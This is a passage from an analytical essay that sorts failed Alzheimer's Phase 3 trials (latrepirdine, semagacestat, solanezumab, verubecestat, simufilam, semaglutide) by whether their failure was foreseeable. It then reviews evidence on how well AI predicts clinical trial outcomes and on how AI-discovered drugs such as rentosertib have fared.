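A strong drug would therefore save a lot of time here too, but the rate at which people worsen matters just as much. Companies can get an answer within a few years by choosing people who are close to having symptoms, as PrevenTRON does. But those people are also likely to have the most tau already, so they may be nearly as hard to help as patients. A trial of treatment at the very start of the disease would have to run much longer or enroll many more people. Enrolling 16,000 people would in theory cut the 7.5 years in the table to about nine months, but a drug that protects nerve cells may take years to make a visible difference, and adding participants would not shorten that time.

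The wait is partly a matter of money and partly a hard limit. The death of nerve cells is an even harder limit, at least for drugs that only slow or stop the disease. Poor access to the brain and brain swelling are less fixed, because a redesigned antibody has already greatly reduced both. These two problems also affect when treatment can start. A one-in-four chance of brain swelling might be acceptable to someone losing their memory, but it is hard to justify for a healthy 60-year-old who may never have symptoms.

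### Could the shuttle or early treatment have come sooner?

The shuttle is one of the better cases for smarter AI. Researchers in Oxford reported in 1984 that the brain's small blood vessels are rich in transferrin receptors, and in 1991 an American group used an antibody to that receptor to carry a drug into the brains of rats. The design still worked badly 20 years later. In 2011 scientists at Genentech, which Roche owns, found one reason. Antibodies that bound the receptor tightly tended to stay stuck in the vessel wall, and weaker binding let more of them reach the brain. In 2014 a Roche group found that one receptor-binding fragment worked much better than two, because two made the cell destroy the antibody.

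Both fixes were design ideas that researchers could test in mice within days or weeks, without waiting for patients to decline. An AI designer working from the 1991 result could plausibly have found them many years earlier, but it would have needed laboratories to make and test its variants. It would also have had to wait for reliable ways of manufacturing antibodies with different arms, which came only between the mid-1990s and about 2011. Finding safety problems required animal work too. In 2013 Genentech reported that some of its shuttle antibodies killed young red blood cells in mice, and it had to change the design.

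By 1991 the German anatomists Heiko and Eva Braak had described how tangles spread through the brain in stages, beginning in people with no symptoms. After the 1996 cell counts, an AI reading the research would have had good reason to recommend treating people before they fell ill, but many scientists were already reaching that conclusion. Large trials of anti-inflammatory drugs and ginkgo in healthy older people had begun by 2001, though researchers had no way to tell which participants had amyloid, and neither treatment prevented dementia.

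Researchers could have worked around the lack of scans by studying inherited Alzheimer's, because from the early 1990s a genetic test could identify people who would develop it. The Dominantly Inherited Alzheimer Network didn't begin enrolling affected families until 2008, and its first drug trial started in 2012. An AI adviser could reasonably have urged funders to set up such a network a decade sooner. For much of that decade, though, the network would have had no suitable amyloid drug to test. The leading candidate around 2000, the AN-1792 vaccine, proved unsafe.

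## Which failures could have been foreseen at the time

If Alzheimer's research failed mainly because companies backed poor ideas, a good enough reader of the evidence should have been able to predict many of the failures. If it failed because experiments were slow or the biology was difficult, even an excellent reader would usually have had to wait for the result. One way to compare these explanations is to look only at the evidence that existed when individual Phase 3 trials began.

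The six programs below tested latrepirdine, semagacestat, solanezumab (in people with symptoms), verubecestat and the other BACE inhibitors, simufilam, and semaglutide. They tried very different approaches, but each failure can go into one of three groups.

- Not knowable: the evidence that would have predicted the failure did not exist yet.
- Missed: the evidence existed, but the people deciding overlooked it or misread it.
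- Overridden: they saw the warning and went ahead anyway.

Greater intelligence alone would prevent only the failures that people could have foreseen from the available evidence but missed. Some failures could not have been foreseen without a new experiment. Where someone warned of a failure and was overruled, preventing it would have required a person with the power and motive to act on the warning.

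### What a foreseeable failure looks like

In *A Critique of the Drug Discovery and Phase 3 Clinical Programs*, Karran and Hardy (2014) reviewed six amyloid drugs that had failed in Phase 3. For each drug, they asked what idea the company was testing, whether laboratory data supported it, and whether early human trials showed the drug doing its intended job. Most of the six had not been shown to do that job, so the failed trials did not properly test the ideas behind them.

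Their clearest example is tarenflurbil, a pill meant to make the body produce shorter, less harmful forms of amyloid. In cells, the drug needed a concentration of about 250 micromolar to have half its full effect. In the spinal fluid of volunteers on the highest dose, it reached about 1.2 micromolar, roughly 200 times too little, and amyloid there did not fall. The drug's developers still tested it on 1,646 people for 18 months, and it did nothing, which they could have predicted by comparing the two concentrations.

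Karran and Hardy wrote in 2014, after all six drugs had failed. They admit that hindsight makes gaps easy to find, but add that people knew about some of them at the time. Hardy also has a stake in the answer, because blaming the drugs protects his own hypothesis. But later trials, which were a fairer test, supported their reasoning. They had written that nobody had yet tested whether clearing established plaques helps patients. Lecanemab and donanemab later cleared plaques and slowed decline, and in *Anti-amyloid therapies work for Alzheimer's disease*, Hardy (2023) declared that the argument over whether such drugs slow the disease was settled.

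### Latrepirdine

Latrepirdine, also called Dimebon, is an old Russian allergy drug. *A novel use for an old drug* (Brucki, 2008) summarizes its Phase 2 trial, in which 183 patients at 11 Russian sites took the drug or a placebo for 26 weeks. On the main thinking test, treated patients improved by about 2 points while the placebo group worsened by more than 2. The drug also did better than the placebo on every other measure, and it kept its advantage when the trial was extended to a year. None of the other five drugs had a Phase 2 result as good.

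The American company Medivation began a Phase 3 trial in mid-2008, and Pfizer paid $225 million that September to join the program. In the trial, 598 people took either the drug or a placebo for 26 weeks, and the drug showed no benefit.

The warning sign was that nobody knew how dimebon, an allergy drug, could treat Alzheimer's. When the trial failed, there were no published tests of dimebon's effects on Alzheimer's-like disease in living animals, according to *Preclinical study of dimebon on β-amyloid-mediated neuropathology in Alzheimer's disease*. Wu, Li and Bezprozvanny (2008), in *Evaluation of Dimebon in cellular model of Huntington's disease*, found that the drug protected diseased nerve cells at 50 micromolar but not at 5 or 10. This seemingly damning result came out in October 2008, months after Phase 3 had started.

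Wendler and Wehling (2012) argue in *Translatability scoring in drug development* that latrepirdine was likely to fail. They rated drugs on 13 items, such as animal models and biomarkers, using evidence from before Phase 3. A total above 4 means low risk, and latrepirdine scored 0.6. However, a low score mostly measures how little anyone knows about a drug. The FDA approved the antidepressant vilazodone even though it scored only 2.6 and had five unsuccessful Phase 2 trials.

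Researchers still disagree about why the two latrepirdine trials gave conflicting results. Eckert, Gaca and colleagues (2018) suggest in *Mitochondrial Pharmacology of Dimebon (Latrepirdine) Calls for a New Look* that the trials enrolled different kinds of patients. The Phase 3 placebo group barely declined, so a drug had little decline to slow.

Gorin, Pozdnyakov and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy and safety of DMB-I (latrepirdine) therapy in mild to moderate dementia*, blame differences in the drug's crystal form. In their trial of 135 Russian patients, the higher dose of a new form beat placebo by 3.4 points on the thinking test. They say both doses worked, but the lower one missed the trial's own threshold for success. They registered the trial retrospectively, and Gorin works for a company, so the result needs repeating elsewhere.

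Latrepirdine's failure could not have been known in advance. A careful reader in 2008 would have doubted the drug, but the best available evidence, a randomized trial in patients, favored it. Settling the doubt required repeating that trial in other countries, as Medivation did.

### Semagacestat

Semagacestat blocks gamma-secretase, the enzyme that makes the final cut releasing amyloid. The same enzyme cuts many other proteins, including Notch, which helps determine what type a cell becomes. In cell tests by Eli Lilly, the drug's maker, semagacestat was only about three times as potent at blocking the amyloid cut as at blocking the Notch cut. Lilly therefore couldn't raise the dose much without causing harm.

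Its Phase 2 trial gave 51 patients the drug or a placebo for 14 weeks. Some treated patients developed rashes or changes in hair color, both signs of disrupted Notch signaling. Scores on the cognitive test were slightly worse at both doses, though the trial was far too small for the difference to mean much. In their 2008 report, quoted in Alzforum's *Lilly Halts IDENTITY Trials as Patients Worsen on Secretase Inhibitor*, the investigators called the drug tolerable, "although not without risk", and said they couldn't fully assess its risks and benefits. They still considered larger trials justified because the drug might slow the disease.

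Lilly began Phase 3 in the second quarter of 2008 and planned to treat 2,600 people for 76 weeks. It stopped in August 2010 because patients on the higher dose were doing worse than those on placebo and because treated patients had more skin cancer.

Different experts place this failure in each of the three groups. De Strooper, in *Lessons from a failed γ-secretase Alzheimer trial*, argued in 2014 that people had drawn the wrong lesson from it. According to Alzforum's summary of his argument, Lilly missed evidence in its own Phase 2 data that the planned dosing might backfire. The drug has a half-life of about 2.5 hours, so a day after each pill only about a thousandth of it is left. The enzyme in patients therefore swung daily between nearly blocked and fully active.

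Paul Aisen, who worked on the Phase 2 trial, replied that taking the drug twice a day would have been too toxic. He thinks the burden of the disease justified a large trial despite an imperfect understanding of the drug.

Part of the failure also could not have been known in 2008. According to *Semagacestat Is a Pseudo-Inhibitor of γ-Secretase* (2017), some of semagacestat's effects differ from those of switching off γ-secretase, and the drug makes by-products build up inside cells.

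An expert's judgment of the same drug can change, as Hardy's did with semagacestat. In 2014 Karran and Hardy praised its development as robust and wrote that Lilly had definitively shown the drug acting on its target in people. That judgment rests on a study in which a single 140 mg dose halved amyloid production for 12 hours. Two years later, in *The amyloid hypothesis of Alzheimer's disease at 25 years*, Selkoe and Hardy (2016) wrote that there was no direct proof that the drug lowered amyloid effectively in humans. This fits the Phase 3 results, which showed no fall in amyloid in spinal fluid.

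Lilly's decision to go ahead with semagacestat is best described as overriding known warnings. The company couldn't have known that patients' thinking would get worse, but it knew that the safety margin was narrow and that Phase 2 had shown no benefit. An AI reader might have helped more once the trials were running, because in August 2009, a year before Lilly stopped treating patients, researchers in Munich reported that the drug destroyed connections between nerve cells in healthy mice.

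### Solanezumab

Lilly expected that using solanezumab to soak up loose amyloid in the blood would draw more of it out of the brain, until the plaques dissolved. Mouse experiments strongly supported the first step but not the second. In 2008 Peter Seubert and colleagues at Elan, which was developing bapineuzumab, reported three experiments with the mouse version of solanezumab. The antibody failed to reduce plaques whether they started treatment before or after plaques had formed.

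Lilly had a reason to discount the mouse results. In its 12-week Phase 2 trial of 52 patients, one form of amyloid rose in the spinal fluid, which could have been a sign that plaques were dissolving. In 2009 the company began two Phase 3 trials of about 1,000 people each.

The apparent benefit in people with mild disease came mainly from the first trial. The second was still running, so Lilly made those patients' scores on a cognitive test its main endpoint. The drug failed on that endpoint, so the first proper retest had already failed to confirm the benefit, although pooling the two trials made it look significant again. Scans showed no effect on plaques, and the drug changed neither tau in spinal fluid nor brain shrinkage.

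Lilly's third trial fixed one flaw by requiring a positive amyloid scan, since about a quarter of the mild patients in the earlier trials had no amyloid. But it kept the same dose and length. People on the drug declined 11% less on the main test than people on placebo, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

This failure belongs in the missed group. Everyone could see that the drug didn't clear plaques and that the retest had failed, but able people still hoped it would work. Karran and Hardy described both problems and then wrote that the benefit would be "extremely important" if the third trial confirmed it. An AI without their hopes would probably have given that trial poor odds. It couldn't have ruled out a small benefit, and the final result doesn't rule one out either.

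### Verubecestat and the other BACE inhibitors

Merck began its first large trial of verubecestat in November 2012, in people with mild to moderate dementia. It checked safety in the first 200 patients before enrolling the rest, but ran no separate Phase 2 trial to look for a benefit.

Four months earlier, researchers had reported the protective Icelandic gene variant. It makes APP harder for BACE to cut, so it looked like a natural test of the drug, but carriers make less amyloid all their lives, while Merck was treating people who already had dementia. Mohs, chief scientific officer of the Global Alzheimer's Platform Foundation, calls the variant a "proof of concept" for a prevention trial.

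There were two other reasons for doubt. First, animal studies of gamma-secretase inhibitors had shown that making less amyloid prevents new plaques but does not remove old ones. Second, BACE also cuts proteins that nerve cells need. *Current Research Therapeutic Strategies for Alzheimer's Disease Treatment* gives the example of neuregulin-1, which helps build the insulation around nerve fibers. That review came out in 2016, but scientists had known since 2006 that mice without BACE have too little of this insulation.

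A good reader could therefore have predicted that verubecestat would do little for people with dementia, but the harm was much harder to predict. Patients with milder symptoms did worse on the drug than on placebo, and *Therapeutic agents for Alzheimer's disease* reports that the drug also sped up shrinkage of the hippocampus. Treating people earlier, as the genetic evidence suggested, would not have avoided this problem, because two other BACE inhibitors later worsened thinking in people who had no symptoms when they enrolled.

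Specialists who had just critiqued the earlier failures did not predict that verubecestat would fail. In 2014 Karran and Hardy said the field awaited its results "with great interest". In the Alzforum discussion, Todd Golde, another amyloid researcher, wrote that BACE inhibitors seemed well tolerated and should show whether making less amyloid helps. The failure could not have been foreseen, although Merck could have chosen better patients for its first trial.

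### Simufilam

Simufilam, from the Texas company Cassava Sciences, was supposed to restore the normal shape of the protein filamin A. Most of the supporting research came from Cassava's scientists and one collaborator at the City University of New York.

In May 2020 the company announced that the drug had failed to improve markers in patients' spinal fluid in a 28-day Phase 2 trial of 64 patients. It then had the samples analyzed again in the collaborator's laboratory and announced in September that the drug had worked. In a later study without a placebo group, patients' scores on thinking tests rose, but scores can rise for a while because patients have practiced the tests or hope to improve.

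In August 2021 a lawyer asked the FDA to halt testing of Cassava's drug, alleging that some of the underlying research contained manipulated images and data. His clients were two scientists who had bet against Cassava's shares, so they stood to gain, but anyone could examine the images. Cassava began two Phase 3 trials that autumn, with 804 and 1,125 people, and both failed.

Cassava's Phase 3 trials are the clearest case of an overridden warning. The reversed Phase 2 result and the allegations were public before the first Phase 3 patient enrolled. An AI could have found suspicious images sooner, but people had already found them and the trials went ahead. In 2024 Cassava paid $40 million to settle US government charges that it had misled investors about the Phase 2 results, without admitting or denying them. Those charges don't count as a warning because they rested partly on details that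 were not public in 2021.

### Semaglutide

Semaglutide, which Novo Nordisk sells for diabetes and obesity, had unusually good support from existing data. In Danish health records, people with diabetes who took drugs of its type developed dementia less often. Novo also pooled three randomized trials that had tested such drugs for heart safety in 15,820 people. Dementia occurred in 15 people on the drugs and 32 on placebo. An effect on dementia was also plausible because the drugs reduce inflammation and protect blood vessels.

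There were reasons for caution. The pooled trials recorded only 47 cases, and more than half of the participants were in a trial of liraglutide, an older drug related to semaglutide. A 2016 trial of liraglutide in 38 people with Alzheimer's had found no effect on thinking, though it was too small to be conclusive. In 2020 Novo's own scientists reported that semaglutide reached only a few parts of the brain in rodents, mainly those that control appetite.

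Novo skipped Phase 2 and began two Phase 3 trials in 2021, with 3,808 people in total. All participants had early symptoms and confirmed amyloid. The main endpoint was the change in CDR-SB after two years. In November 2025 the company reported that some disease markers had improved but decline had not slowed.

Patient records had misled researchers before. Karran and Hardy describe a study of insurance claims in which people treated with immunoglobulin, a mixture of antibodies from donated blood, were 42% less likely to receive an Alzheimer's diagnosis. Immunoglobulin then failed in a Phase 3 trial of 390 patients. Anti-inflammatory painkillers had also looked protective in many population studies before failing in trials.

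Such patterns can arise even if the drug does nothing. Doctors may offer a newer drug to healthier patients, and people whose memory is starting to slip may be less likely to seek it out. More records make an estimate more precise but don't remove this kind of bias. In 2024, while Novo's trials were running, researchers at Case Western Reserve University analyzed the records of about a million Americans with diabetes, using methods designed to imitate a randomized trial. Semaglutide users had a 40% to 70% lower risk of a first Alzheimer's diagnosis within three years than people on other diabetes drugs. An effect that large and fast would be surprising in a disease that develops over decades, so it probably came partly from bias.

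The records could still be partly right. They covered people with diabetes who had no dementia yet, while Novo treated people who already had Alzheimer's symptoms. Semaglutide might prevent some dementia, perhaps by preventing strokes, and still do nothing for those patients.

No one could have known in advance that Novo's trials would fail. A pattern in existing data had suggested a reasonable idea to test, but an AI with every record available in 2021 would probably have found the same pattern and been more confident in it. A cautious AI might have taken the immunoglobulin case into account and lowered its estimate of success. Novo had already compared the trials to a lottery ticket, and a company with its profits could reasonably pay for a small chance at the first effective pill.

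### Did institutions override the evidence?

Guth argues that decisions like these failed more for institutional reasons than scientific ones. He says that companies followed a path the FDA had already accepted, that amyloid researchers dominated the panels that judged grants and papers, and that executives feared shareholders. Executives take the blame at once if they cancel a billion-dollar program, but they can blame the biology if they run the trial and it fails. If Guth is right, most failures belong in the overridden group, and smarter AI would have changed little.

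His main evidence is a table of the 12 largest trials that failed or were stopped early. For each, he lists a rival theory of the disease that was supposedly in print when the trial began. This is a weak test, because a rival theory is not a prediction that a particular drug will fail. The discovery that amyloid can kill microbes, for example, didn't show that solanezumab would fail.

Some of the dates are also wrong. Guth matches verubecestat's second trial with a 2014 paper warning about BACE, but that trial began in November 2013. He matches a trial of the diabetes drug pioglitazone, which also began in 2013, with a 2015 review. He writes that the third BACE inhibitor entered Phase 3 after the first two had failed to show a benefit, but by his own account it did so in October 2016, four months before Merck stopped the first verubecestat trial. There were no earlier results yet for companies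 to ignore. This timing supports the view that slow experiments were the problem.

The claim about the FDA has a similar flaw. The agency first accepted amyloid removal as grounds for approving an Alzheimer's drug in June 2021, after all 12 trials had started. Companies therefore couldn't have been following that decision when they began the trials, although they may have hoped for it.

Guth's point about executives is stronger, and it fits Scannell's account of industry scientists who kept quiet about bad models to protect their projects. But Guth worked from public records, not minutes of the meetings, so he can't show what the people at those meetings knew or why they went ahead.

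There is some evidence that better decision rules help. AstraZeneca began requiring its teams to show that a target mattered, that enough drug reached it and that they had the right patients. Across all diseases, the share of its drug candidates that got through Phase 3 rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016, according to Deep Phenotype's *Sources & Evidence*. Other things also changed at the company, and these figures cover only one company. Still, the rules required discipline rather than superhuman intelligence. The company attributed most of the remaining failures to scientific hypotheses that turned out to be wrong.

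### How hindsight distorts the sorting

Almost every Alzheimer's drug fails, so anyone who always predicts failure will nearly always be right. George Perry, Rudy Castellani and Mark Smith, who think amyloid protects the brain, had argued since 2000 that drugs against it would fail, and they reminded Alzforum's readers of this when semagacestat failed. They did predict the failure, but the same reasoning would have led them to reject lecanemab.

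A fair audit therefore has to apply the same tests to drugs that worked. When lecanemab's Phase 3 trial began in March 2019, its Phase 2 trial had missed its endpoint, and APOE-e4 carriers had been unevenly distributed between the groups. Earlier amyloid antibodies had failed, and Biogen stopped both aducanumab trials that same month. If lecanemab had failed too, people would now cite it as a clear case of going ahead despite warnings. But unlike solanezumab, lecanemab had visibly cleared plaques in patients, which is the kind of evidence Karran and Hardy had asked for.

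Wendler and Wehling's scoring does not show that semagacestat's failure could have been foreseen. They gave the drug a score of 1.28, but added that a drug should score zero if its developers relied on plaques as a biomarker. That rule would also have eliminated lecanemab and donanemab. They justified the rule partly by saying that semagacestat had not improved patients' symptoms, which nobody could have known before Phase 3.

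In hindsight, the warnings that came true also stand out from the many that didn't. In the Alzforum discussion, Randall Bateman recalls that Merck stopped developing statins, the cholesterol drugs, after hearing that a rival had seen what looked like cancer in animals. Work stalled for three years before further research showed that the changes were not cancer. If Merck had never resumed, it would have given up one of the most useful kinds of drug ever made.

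After Johnson & Johnson's tau antibody failed in November 2025, *When Will Pharma Learn?* called the outcome "predictable in every meaningful sense" because lowering a marker of disease does not necessarily help patients. That is true, but it applies equally to drugs that slowed decline. A useful forecast would have been written down before the result and given this antibody worse odds than those drugs.

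### The tally

| Program | Phase 3 began | Group | Best case for another group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latrepirdine | 2008 | Not knowable | Missed: nobody had shown how it could work |
| Semagacestat | 2008 | Overridden | Missed: early data showed the dosing problem |
| Solanezumab | 2009 | Missed | Overridden: Lilly knew the retest had failed |
| Verubecestat | 2012 | Not knowable | Missed: the genetic evidence pointed to prevention |
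| Simufilam | 2021 | Overridden | None as strong |
| Semaglutide | 2021 | Not knowable | Missed: similar patterns in records had misled before |

On these judgments, three of the six failures were not knowable, two were overridden and one, solanezumab, was missed, so solanezumab is the only failure that intelligence alone would have prevented. Latrepirdine and semagacestat were the hardest to classify, and counting both as missed would raise that total to three. Accepting every argument for "missed" in the last column would raise it to five. A reader who thinks Lilly understood the odds on solanezumab would count none.

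The number of missed failures depends about as much on which drugs are counted as on how each is judged. Karran and Hardy's six included tarenflurbil, immunoglobulin and tramiprosate (a drug meant to stop amyloid from clumping), and they found none of those three failures surprising. Adding solanezumab could bring the count to four of the six, provided the companies had misread the gaps in their data rather than accepted them. Drugs with such obvious gaps were more common before about 2010, so an AI reader would have prevented more failures if it had started early.

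Stopping a doomed trial saves money and spares patients, but it doesn't produce a better drug. If Lilly had canceled solanezumab's third trial in 2013, its 2,129 patients could have joined other trials, but no drug that would clearly have helped them was ready for Phase 3, and lecanemab had only just entered Phase 2.

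## What AI systems have shown so far in predicting trials and finding drugs

Estimates of how many past failures intelligence alone would have prevented depend heavily on who makes them. A fairer test is to ask AI to predict trials whose results nobody knows yet, and several groups have now tried this. Companies have also run human trials of drugs that AI helped find. Together, these efforts provide some direct evidence of how well AI can predict trial results and help design drugs.

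### Why past trials are a poor test

The easy way to test a model is to show it the designs of old trials and ask how they turned out, but this test is prone to leakage, meaning the model has already seen the answers.

Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, measured how much this matters. Four language models estimated the chance that each of 675 Phase 3 cancer trials ran to completion rather than stopping early. About three quarters of the trials were completed. Each model's score, the AUC, is the chance that it gives a randomly picked completed trial a higher probability than a randomly picked stopped one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

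Some of the leakage came from the trial records. The US registry first lists the planned number of patients and later replaces it with the number who joined, so a trial that stopped early looks small. Planned enrollment did not predict completion. The ratio of actual to planned enrollment scored 0.76 by itself, better than a statistical model that used every field in the current record.

The models had also memorized many of the trials. Fezzi removed each trial's title and registry number and asked the models to identify it from the design. They gave the exact eight-digit registry number, which nobody could work out from the design alone, for 43% to 69% of the trials.

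The usual safeguard is to test a model only on outcomes that became known after its training data ended. Fezzi found 136 trials that the registry first listed as completed or stopped after December 1, 2025, the training cutoff for GPT-5.5. The table gives the AUC with enrollment figures withheld.

| Model | 675 past trials | 136 newer trials |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
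| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Statistical model without language | 0.56 | 0.57 |

Claude and GPT-5.5 still did better than guessing on the newer trials, but the other two may not have. Claude's training ran until June 2026, so its training data could have included some of these outcomes. That probably doesn't explain its lead over GPT-5.5, because the lead was largest on the 43 trials that ended after June, though only nine of those had stopped early. The newer trials may also have been harder to predict, so being unable to recall outcomes from training may not explain the whole drop.

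Completing a trial is also very different from succeeding in it. In Fezzi's full sample, lack of benefit was the stated reason for stopping in only 16% of the stopped trials. Solanezumab's third trial ran to the end and failed, so it would have counted as completed in this test.

### Forecasts of results nobody had seen

*CT Open* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) sets up a public competition to predict whether drugs work. Its software searches the web for any sign, such as a press release or conference abstract, that a trial's results were out before the cutoff date, and drops the trial if it finds one. A researcher then spent hours checking each of 50 trials by hand and found no such sign for 49. The other was doubtful because of a blurry photograph of a conference poster on LinkedIn.

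Models were tested on 314 trials that reported results after January 2025 and 240 that reported after August 2025. The table shows how often the models correctly predicted whether a trial met its endpoint, on a measure where guessing scores 50%.

| Model | After January 2025 | After August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 58% |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 72% | 66% |
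| Small neural network | 72% | 68% |

Claude Opus 4.5's fall looks like leakage, because its training data ran to August 2025 and could have included the first set of results. But GPT-5 fell about as far, and Wang and colleagues don't list it as at risk of leakage. The second set may just have been harder. Luck could also have contributed, because there were only about 80 questions of this kind in the first set and 150 in the second.

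Most of the questions were instead about whether patients on the treatment did significantly better than the comparison group. GPT-5 got 71% of these right in the first set and 74% in the second, compared with 64% and 68% for the better of the two simple models. That is a small but real advantage. Both language models were well behind the best available by late 2026.

Wang and colleagues also gave the models earlier research to read before forecasting. Animal and observational studies consistently made the forecasts worse, while results from about 15 similar completed trials sometimes made them better. This fits the history of Alzheimer's drugs, most of which had looked good in mice. It also weakens the case that an AI reading the literature in 1995 would have helped, because it would have had plenty of laboratory studies but hardly any completed trials of disease-modifying drugs.

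### Brain diseases and comparisons with experts

*Statistical NLP for Optimization of Clinical Trial Success Prediction in Pharmaceutical R&D* (Doane, 2025) describes a model that predicts whether brain disease trials will succeed, built from BioBERT, an older language model trained on medical text. Doane worked at Biogen, which helped pay for the research. Doane planned to train the model on trials from before 2019 and test it on later ones. The model reached an AUC of 0.74, and its average squared error was 40% lower than that of forecasts based on industry success rates.

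The industry rates were an easy baseline to beat. The model's squared error was 0.185, which implies about 0.31 for the industry rates, worse than the 0.25 from giving every trial a 50% chance. Neuroscience also covers many conditions, so a model could do well partly by learning in which diseases trials fail most often, which wouldn't help anyone choose between two Alzheimer's drugs.

Babylon Biosciences, an Alzheimer's startup, worked with OpenAI on a similar model. According to Fierce Biotech's *With fine-tuned AI models, OpenAI, Babylon aim to predict clinical trial successes*, they trained OpenAI's o3-mini further on scientific papers and findings from 430 trials, using a grading system designed by Babylon's drug developers. Babylon's founder, Sacha Schermerhorn, said that models start out too optimistic because "every molecule ever published has cured some rodent model." The model's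 AUC rose from 0.65 to 0.84 on trials whose results the researchers had hidden. Leakage is still possible, because o3-mini's original training data could have included information about those trials.

The best safeguard is to publish a forecast before the result is known. BioinvestGPT, a Danish company that simulates trials, gave Reuters its forecasts for several drugs in July 2026. It was right about five of the first six trials to report results, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*. Coin tosses would do at least that well about one time in nine. The five trials Reuters named tested a muscular dystrophy treatment, a melanoma treatment, two heart drugs and a pneumococcal vaccine. Formation Bio, which uses AI to speed up trials, also locks its forecasts in dated records, but its *Introducing Delphi* describes only a few of them and gives no overall accuracy.

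How AI compares with human specialists at predicting drug trials is less clear. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) used general questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and found that the best models of the time seemed to beat the crowd but did clearly worse than expert forecasters. Those experts specialized in forecasting rather than pharmacology. The specialists who eagerly awaited verubecestat's results did not foresee its failure, so matching Alzheimer's experts may not be very hard.

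These scores also may not carry over to Alzheimer's, where nearly all trials fail. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models matched a specialized prediction system overall but tended to miss the trials that failed. A test on Alzheimer's trials alone would also be hard to interpret, because a model's AUC would depend mostly on where it ranked the two clear successes, lecanemab and donanemab.

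Suppose, though, that a company had a model with Doane's AUC of 0.74 and 100 Alzheimer's drugs, of which five would succeed. Assume the model's scores for good and bad drugs follow bell curves of the same width. If the company dropped the 50 drugs with the lowest scores, it would lose about one of the five good ones, and the success rate among the rest would rise from 5% to about 8%. The company would save a great deal of money, but it would still have to run 50 trials to find about four drugs.

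### How AI-derived drugs have done in trials

The most quoted success rates come from *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), an analysis by the consulting firm BCG. It found that AI-discovered molecules had success rates of 80% to 90% in Phase 1 and about 40% in Phase 2. ProMarket puts the number of molecules at about two dozen and describes the net effect as positive but modest.

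The Phase 2 figure is very uncertain because it comes from only about ten molecules. If four of ten succeed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. Sources also disagree about the industry's usual success rate, which is the basis for comparison. ProMarket calls 40% the ordinary rate, while the data company PitchBook, quoted in BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*, gives an average of 29%.

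The high Phase 1 success rate may reflect AI's help in making molecules that the body absorbs and tolerates well. PitchBook suggests that it may reflect better choice of targets, but that seems unlikely because Phase 1 mainly tests safety, and the benefit of a better target would show up in Phase 2. Safety problems stopped some Alzheimer's drugs, such as the AN-1792 vaccine, but most of the famous ones got through Phase 1 and then failed to help patients.

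Later figures are a little lower. IQVIA (2026), a company that runs trials and sells health data, found that AI-enabled programs at emerging companies had a 75% Phase 1 success rate over the latest three years. "AI-enabled" is a looser category than "AI-discovered," so the difference may not reflect a decline. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, warns that the early advantage may not continue in later phases.

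As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026) by IntuitionLabs, which sells AI services to drug companies. IntuitionLabs counts rentosertib as the most advanced such drug. Takeda's psoriasis pill zasocitinib is further along, having succeeded in Phase 3 in late 2025, but people disagree about whether it is an AI drug because its inventors relied heavily on physics-based simulation. It blocks TYK2, an enzyme that an approved psoriasis drug already targets.

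### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. It is the fullest example so far of drug discovery with AI because its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI both to choose the target and to design the molecule. One program ranked possible targets from gene activity data and published research, and the company picked TNIK, an enzyme studied mostly in cancer. Another program proposed molecules to block it. Insilico made and tested fewer than 80 of them and had its candidate in about 18 months. The first human trial began within about 30 months of the project's start, compared with the 50 months of laboratory work estimated earlier for an Alzheimer's drug.

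In June 2025 Insilico and its collaborators published a Phase 2 trial of 71 patients in China, who took one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, but the researchers also measured how much air patients could force out of their lungs. That amount rose by 98 milliliters on the highest daily dose and fell by 20 on placebo. Those two groups had only 18 and 17 people, and the plausible ranges for their results overlap, so the result is promising but not convincing. According to IntuitionLabs, the researchers cautioned in the paper that AI-discovered drugs had so far failed in Phase 2 about as often as others. By mid-2026 Insilico had announced and registered a Phase 3 trial.

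Rentosertib is good evidence that AI can shorten the laboratory stage. It was also quicker to test than an Alzheimer's drug, because a breathing test can detect a change in lung function within 12 weeks, rather than the 18 months needed in Alzheimer's trials.

### Failures, including two in brain diseases

The closest case to Alzheimer's is a drug for ALS, a disease that kills the nerve cells controlling movement. Verge Genomics used AI to analyze tissue from patients' brains and spinal cords, and chose its target from the results. This is roughly what critics of animal testing recommend. Bilodeau reports that the drug, VRG50635, failed to get beyond an early trial. The failure shows that starting from human tissue isn't enough to find the right target, though one failure doesn't show that the method is bad.

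Recursion used AI to analyze images of cells and found that an existing compound, REC-994, might treat clusters of abnormal blood vessels in the brain. In a Phase 2 trial of 62 people, scans suggested that the higher dose might be shrinking the clusters. The apparent effect disappeared with longer follow-up, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025. AI-designed molecules can also be dangerous. Schrödinger, a company that designs drugs by computer, halted development of SGR-2921 in August 2025 after two deaths related to the treatment.

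### Designing proteins that bind

AI's progress in design is clearest in the laboratory. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code, work that usually requires specialized biology models. Researchers made proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs and found evidence that some bound to each of the five targets they tried. About 11% of the designs bound, according to a UA.News summary of a report in *Nature*. Specialized models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates.

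A hit rate of 11% is useful when a laboratory can test hundreds of designs in a few weeks, since it needs only a few good ones. But binding is an early step, and a drug also has to reach the right tissue, stay there long enough, avoid doing harm and help the patient. Shaywitz (2026), in *AI in Drug R&D*, points out that public databases list more than a million molecules with known biological activity, while only thousands of drugs are on the market.

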